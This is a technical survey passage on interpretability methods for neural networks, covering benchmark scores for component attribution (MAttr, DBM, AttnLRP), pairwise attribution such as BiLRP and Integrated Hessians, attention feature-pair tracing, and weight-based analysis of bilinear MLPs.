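*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient methods, LRP variants and learned masks on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Each method ranks a model's attention heads and MLPs by importance to a task. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second input. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains, on a scale where the full model scores 1.

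Repeating this for sets of different sizes gives a curve, and the area under it is the CPR score. A random ranking scores about 0.25. As with LTP's component scores, a small set can do better than the full model, so CPR can exceed 1.

A learned mask gives each component a number that controls how much of its original activation to keep, and training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's answer. Differentiable binary masking (DBM) adds a penalty for keeping too many components. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) instead chooses a random limit on the number of components kept at each training step, so it learns one ranking for sets of all sizes.

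The table shows CPR on the validation data. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen2.5 | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 | Addition, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 | Hard ARC, Llama 3.1 | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| RelP with attention rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
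| RelP without attention rule | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| IG, ten steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| DBM | 1.72 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| MAttr | 1.83 | 1.57 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.77 | 2.96 | 2.06 |

MAttr did best on all 12 combinations of task and model. Among the methods in the table that need no training, IG did best on indirect objects in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, while AttnLRP did best on indirect objects in Llama 3.1 and on multiple choice in Qwen2.5. IG, AttnLRP and GIM were almost tied on arithmetic.

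RelP's low scores seem to contradict its high correlations on the same kind of sentence. The scores are low partly because the version Arora and colleagues call RelP holds the attention weights constant, which the original experiments did not. Dropping that rule raises the score on GPT-2 from 0.25 to 1.41.

It doesn't help with indirect objects in Qwen2.5 and lowers the score in Llama 3.1. AttnLRP also splits credit equally at the products inside attention, but it does well in both models. A CPR near 0.25 means that the model recovers only when nearly every component has been restored. One indispensable component ranked near the bottom could cause this even if most other estimates were good. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods disagreed with MAttr mainly about MLPs, not attention heads.

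They also point out that CPR depends mostly on large sets of components. Their second measure, compactness, gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the model still prefers the correct answer. Averages over eight agreement and arithmetic tasks, with individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as the components, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
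| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| IG, ten steps | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| MAttr | 6.22 | 0.56 |

DBM has the second-highest CPR and the lowest compactness. IG beats standard MAttr on compactness, and MAttr narrowly beats IG only when its training concentrates on small sets.

MAttr leads on CPR partly because it is trained to optimize nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. It also tests many components together, so it can learn that a gate is useless without its signal. It needs only 500 backward passes per task for heads and MLPs, but it ranks components for a whole task and doesn't explain individual outputs. Its scores also don't divide up the output. Their total has no meaning, because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

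## Attributing to pairs of inputs and reading bilinear weights

The methods so far score each input or component separately. For a product, another option is to score the pair of factors together. In $3 \cdot 4 = 12$, the pair receives 12, so we don't have to divide the 12 between gate and signal.

This works exactly for a bilinear form, which is a function of two vectors that is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed:

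$$x^\top B\, y = \sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\, x_i\, y_j$$

Every term belongs to one pair of entries, and the terms add up to the output.

An attention score is a bilinear form before the softmax. Multiplying a head's query matrix by its key matrix gives a single matrix, $W_{QK}$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt d$, the score for position $i$ reading from position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Each of these vectors is in turn a sum of features, directions that stand for something in the text, such as "this is a first name". If the features have strengths $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_g$ at the two positions and directions $u_f$ and $u_g$, the score is

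$$z_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} \alpha_f\, \beta_g\; u_f^\top W_{QK}\, u_g$$

Here is a small example with two features on each side. Each entry is the product of the two features' strengths and the weight that $W_{QK}$ gives the pair.

| Query side | Key side: "first name" (strength 3) | Key side: "capital letter" (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (strength 2) | $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.5 = 3.0$ | $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.4$ |
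| "start of a sentence" (strength 1) | $1 \cdot 3 \cdot (-0.1) = -0.3$ | $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.4 = 0.4$ |

The score is 3.5, and most of it comes from one pair. A single score for "first name" would not show that this head attends to names mainly when a name is expected next.

### BiLRP for similarity scores

Some models measure how similar two inputs are. They run both inputs through the same network $\phi$ and take the dot product of the two resulting vectors:

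$$y(x, x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP to explain such scores. It runs LRP on each entry $\phi_m$ separately, once for each input, and then multiplies the results:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(m)}(x')$$

Suppose we compare "cat sleeps" with "kitten runs" and the network outputs two numbers for each phrase. According to LRP, "cat" adds 2 to the first number and "sleeps" adds 1 to the second, while "kitten" adds 3 to the first number and "runs" adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The outputs are $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, and the similarity is $2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 2 = 10$.

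| | kitten | runs |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 2 |
| sleeps | 0 | 2 |

The four pair scores add up to 10. Eberle and colleagues proved that the total is conserved in ReLU networks without biases. Replacing LRP with Gradient × Input gives a simpler method, Hessian × Product, which also conserves the total in these networks but is noisy in deep ones because their gradients are noisy.

"Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models" tested BiLRP on a network trained to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so the correct pairs were known. BiLRP's scores matched these pairs better than those of Hessian × Product, which included some spurious negative scores. The advantage came from the gamma rule, with a small $\gamma$ of 0.09.

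They then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an older image classifier. When comparing faces, the last layer before the classifier relied on little more than the eyes or nose, while a middle layer used more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had become too specialized. A simple classifier trained on each layer's activations supported this, identifying 62% of the faces in one dataset from the middle layer but only 19% from the last. In a video of a corner kick, part of the similarity between frames came from the corner flag rather than the player.

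BiLRP avoids tracking pairs of neurons inside the network, which would take far too much computation. It needs $2h$ backward passes, and Eberle and colleagues reduced VGG-16's output to 100 numbers to keep the number of passes manageable.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) extended BiLRP to transformers. They trained a BERT-based model to count the nouns that two sentences share, then compared each method's pair scores with the true matches. The average cosine similarity (1 is perfect) was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for scores taken directly from the token embeddings.

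This version credits pairs only for the final product between the two sentences. It handles the products inside each sentence with CP-LRP, so a word that acts only by redirecting attention still gets no credit.

### Integrated Hessians

For networks that don't end in a dot product, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed a general method called Integrated Hessians. An IG score is itself a function of the inputs, so they apply IG to it a second time. This measures how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs,

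$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The self-term $\Gamma_{ii}$ is input $i$'s IG score minus its interactions with all other inputs. All the terms add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Scoring pairs can reveal interactions that single-input scores miss, as with exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. One formula for XOR is $f = a + b - 2ab$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 0, and IG with a zero baseline gives both inputs a score of 0, the same as at $(0, 0)$. Integrated Hessians gives each input 0.5 on its own and −1 to the pair, which shows that the two inputs cancel.

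Integrated Hessians divides the value of a simple product between the pair and the individual factors. For $3 \cdot 4$, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral is one quarter, so $\Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = 3$. The pair receives 6, and each factor receives 3. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) objects that a product of two inputs is purely an interaction and proposes a correction. The corrected version assigns single and pairwise effects directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for terms with three or more variables, so the pair receives all 12.

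ReLU networks need another adjustment because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula would give zero for every interaction. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, when computing the explanation, which requires no retraining.

They tested the method on artificial data in which the target was a sum of 20 interactions between ten inputs. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured the rise in its error. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians beat four other interaction methods on all five kinds of interaction, including products, but a figure caption lists an estimate of the Shapley Interaction Index as an exception. That estimate is much slower and would have taken about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

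On film reviews, the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, which correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive. A simpler network that classified the sentence as negative showed negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". Negative adjectives describing the same film interacted positively with one another, because each additional one changes the prediction less.

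### Why attribution graphs leave out attention

Anthropic's attribution graphs describe how a language model's internal features lead to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs made of features that are mostly inactive. They then freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for the prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, and the graph's edges have the weights

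$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of the target feature's input with respect to it. This is Gradient × Input in a network whose products now have only one variable factor. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, once the graph includes nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

The drawback is that the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "Sally". The graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt" before.

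The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to any reason for choosing that option over the others. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless. They suggest attributing attention scores to pairs of features, but warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically.

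### Attributing attention scores to feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, carried out this suggestion. They train sparse autoencoders on the model's main vector at every layer, which gives

$$x = \sum_f a_f\, v_f + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

at each position. They insert this sum for both positions into $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, multiply it out and list the terms by size. The terms, including those that contain a bias or an error, add up to the attention score.

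A second calculation shows which heads matter. If a source feature $s$ influences a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\; A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

to the edge between them. $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions. The researchers look up the heads with the largest contributions and then inspect the feature pairs behind those heads' scores.

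For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of all other heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

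In the multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature at the correct option drew attention, especially in combination with query-side features for answering multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues report that they confirmed this mechanism by weakening the feature at the correct option and adding it to a wrong one.

Pairs matter most in a third example, in which the model answers whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effects. Because the effect of "banana" reverses with the colour, no score for "banana" alone could describe it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query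 side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$.

These are selected cases, and the method has several limitations:

- It explains the attention score but not the competition in the softmax. Suppose one pair of features adds 2 to the score at every position. It might top every list, but removing it would leave all the attention weights unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones.
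- With rotary position encoding, position affects the score without appearing as a feature.
- Where a model normalizes the vector first, the method uses a linear approximation of that step.
- Error terms sometimes hide the next step. In the multiple-choice example, they prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had recognized the correct answer.
- Using sparse autoencoders at every layer avoids having to follow chains of heads, but attributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear.

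The method also leaves the explanation in two parts. The edge weight shows what a head moved, with its attention fixed, and the pair scores show what raised the attention score. The method doesn't combine them into one number for how much a query contributed to the output, as AttnLRP tries to do.

Other researchers look for a few directions in the query-key space instead of a large set of learned features. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and an attention head reads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends this idea to trace circuits from a single forward pass, without a replacement model or patching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the query-key space into low-dimensional parts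 for properties such as a word's category.

### Bilinear MLPs

A gated MLP is not bilinear because one branch passes through an activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, remove this function. A hidden unit with weight vectors $w$ and $v$ then computes

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of such units, so it also has the form $x^\top B\, x$. Because the matrix $B$ depends only on the weights, researchers can study all the interactions behind an output without running the model.

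Both sides of $B$ receive the same vector, so $B_{12}$ and $B_{21}$ multiply the same product $x_1 x_2$ and only their sum matters. Pearce and colleagues replace each by their average, which makes the matrix symmetric:

$$B_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac12\,(B + B^\top)$$

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$ of length 1, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. The output becomes a sum of squares:

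$$x^\top B\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k \cdot x)^2$$

For the product $z = x_1 x_2$, the steps are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. At $(3, 4)$, they contribute

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(3+4)^2}{2} = 12.25, \qquad -\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{(3-4)^2}{2} = -0.25$$

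which add up to 12.

Symmetrizing removes the distinction between gate and signal. If $x_2$ were the gate and $x_1$ the signal, the single 1 in $B$ would move to the opposite corner, but $B_{\text{sym}}$ would be the same. The signal-take-all rule would give different scores in the two cases, although the layer computes the same function.

Each square mixes the pair with terms for single inputs, so the eigenvectors don't divide the 12 between the factors. The 12.25 consists of 2.25 from $x_1^2$, 4 from $x_2^2$ and 6 from the pair, while the −0.25 consists of −2.25, −4 and 6 from the same terms. The contributions also depend on the units. If we measure $x_1$ in units one tenth the size, the same product becomes $0.1 \cdot 30 \cdot 4$, and the two eigenvectors contribute 28.9 and −16.9. A large eigenvector contribution can therefore reflect the scale of the inputs as well as their importance.

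### Findings on images and language

Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits and clothing images. For each class, they computed the matrix $B$ for its output and displayed its eigenvectors as images. The main eigenvectors for digits looked like whole digits or typical strokes, and those for clothing showed edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

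These patterns were stable across networks trained from different starting points, whose top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. Clear images depended on adding noise during training. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign that the network had overfitted.

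In one test with a known answer, a network was trained to detect whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a "1" or that picture's negative. The weights produced one dominant eigenvector, which matched the hidden picture. Because the eigenvector's contribution is squared, it responds equally to the picture and its negative. The test came from a public challenge whose original network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained their own bilinear network.

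In language models, they used sparse autoencoder features to choose which outputs to analyse. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found an output feature that responds to words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". This output feature activates when a feature for negation occurs together with one for negative sentiment, and neither kind has much effect alone.

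Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, explain most of this behavior. They work much like the two eigenvectors of $x_1 x_2$, whose contributions at $(3, 0)$ are 2.25 and −2.25 and cancel. The positive contribution can exceed the negative one only when both inputs are nonzero. An approximation using just the 0.62 and −0.66 eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

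They also measured how well this works for other features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures again cover only inputs on which the feature is active. The correlations also depend on how the features were learned. Training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's other quality measures improved only slightly.

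### The cost of removing the activation function

Most current language models use SwiGLU, so this analysis requires a different model. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of gated MLP in a six-layer transformer with about 30 million parameters. The table shows the loss for each, and lower is better. ReGLU uses ReLU as its activation function.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
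|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. But each training step of the bilinear model was faster, so with equal training time the difference almost disappeared. A more efficient implementation of SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

An existing model can also become bilinear through further training. SwiGLU's activation function is the case $\beta = 1$ of

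$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z)$$

At $\beta = 0$, the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is $z/2$. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its activation function unchanged. This corresponds to assigning the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The gap was still shrinking, and they had tried only one schedule.

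The conversion shows that a model of this size can work without the activation function, but it produces a different model, whose eigenvectors needn't describe how the original TinyLlama worked. For a single input, one could instead hold $\sigma(z)$ constant in the original model, as the identity rule does. With $z = 2$ and $u = 3$, the neuron's output of 5.28 is then $0.88 \cdot zu$, which is bilinear. But $\sigma(z)$ changes with every input, so this would give pair scores for one prompt at a time instead of one matrix for all prompts.

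### Extending the idea to deep networks and attention

Degrees multiply when layers are stacked, so a network of $L$ bilinear layers can reach degree $2^L$. *Weight-based Decomposition* handles a two-layer network by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first and decomposing again. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, and the paper says the procedure is unlikely to be useful by itself for large models.

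*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by analysing the whole network without writing out its full polynomial. Its algorithm ranks the directions between layers by how much they matter to the whole network's function. In a three-layer network that recognises house numbers, it removed about 70% of these directions without lowering accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately suggested between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at each stage, but the joint analysis found between 2 and 13.

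Much of this simplicity arose because the network relied little on multiplying inputs together. In the first two layers, linear terms, which multiply an input by a constant, made up about 90% of the weights' total size. The network recognized 85.4% of the digits. At depths of one to four layers, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

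Attention requires a larger change. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns:

$$a_{ij} = \big(q_i \cdot k_j\big)\big(q'_i \cdot k'_j\big)$$

where $q'$ and $k'$ are a second set of queries and keys. Multiplying this weight by the value gives a polynomial of degree 5. A transformer built from such layers has no softmax, and its weights define one large polynomial.

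They use this to compare networks. $B_{\text{sym}}$ is the same whichever factor is the gate. Similarly, averaging over all orders of the factors gives two networks the same coefficients exactly when they compute the same polynomial. For example, $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$ and $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$ become identical, whereas the equal-split rule gives them different scores. Comparing networks this way detected a backdoor in an image classifier that comparisons on ordinary images missed. However, it doesn't attribute an output to inputs, and coefficient arrays with more than two input axes generally have no set of perpendicular eigenvectors that could be used to do so.

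The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) also describes TensorLens, which rewrites an ordinary transformer as a single linear operator. That operator changes with every input, so TensorLens is closer to holding gates constant for one prompt than to reading fixed interactions from the weights. The survey ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

### Pairs compared with single inputs

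Removing either factor from $3 \cdot 4$, or both, takes away 12. A score of 12 for the pair matches all three cases, but separate scores for the two factors cannot.

Scores for pairs have the same problem with products of three factors that single scores have with products of two. If we divide $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$ equally among its three pairs, each receives 8. Removing the 2 eliminates two pairs, so the predicted drop is 16, but the real drop is 24. The prediction is correct when we remove two or three factors. The total error over all possible removals is 24, compared with 72 for non-negative single scores that add up to the output. Attention multiplies a query, a key and a value, even before we account for the softmax. Scoring larger groups would remove the remaining error, but a three-layer bilinear network with 256 inputs has terms of degree 8, and there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$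 ways to fill eight places from 256 inputs.

Even when attribution is limited to pairs, there can be too many of them. *SmoothHess* (2023) notes that a typical ImageNet image has about 10 billion pairs of input values and that every interaction method faces this problem. With a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs, and a model computes one score for every head and every pair of positions.

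Summing the pair scores for each word makes them easier to read, but again raises the question of how to divide a product. In the similarity example, "cat" would get 8, "sleeps" 2, "kitten" 6 and "runs" 4. These add up to 20, twice the similarity, because each pair counts toward both of its words. Halving them gives the equal-split rule for the final product. Vasileiou and Eberle used such sums to choose the order in which to add words to a sentence. BiLRP's order reconstructed the sentence's vector fastest, but this tested only a ranking of single words.

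None of these experiments shows whether pair scores predict a model's behavior better than per-input scores do on the same task. Eberle, Vasileiou, Janizek and their respective colleagues compared their methods only with simple baselines and other ways of scoring pairs. Kamath and colleagues tested mechanisms by steering features, and Pearce and colleagues compared their eigenvectors with the network's own outputs. A direct test would remove two inputs at once and compare the actual change in output with the changes predicted by a pair method, such as BiLRP or Integrated Hessians, and by a per-input method, such as AttnLRP.
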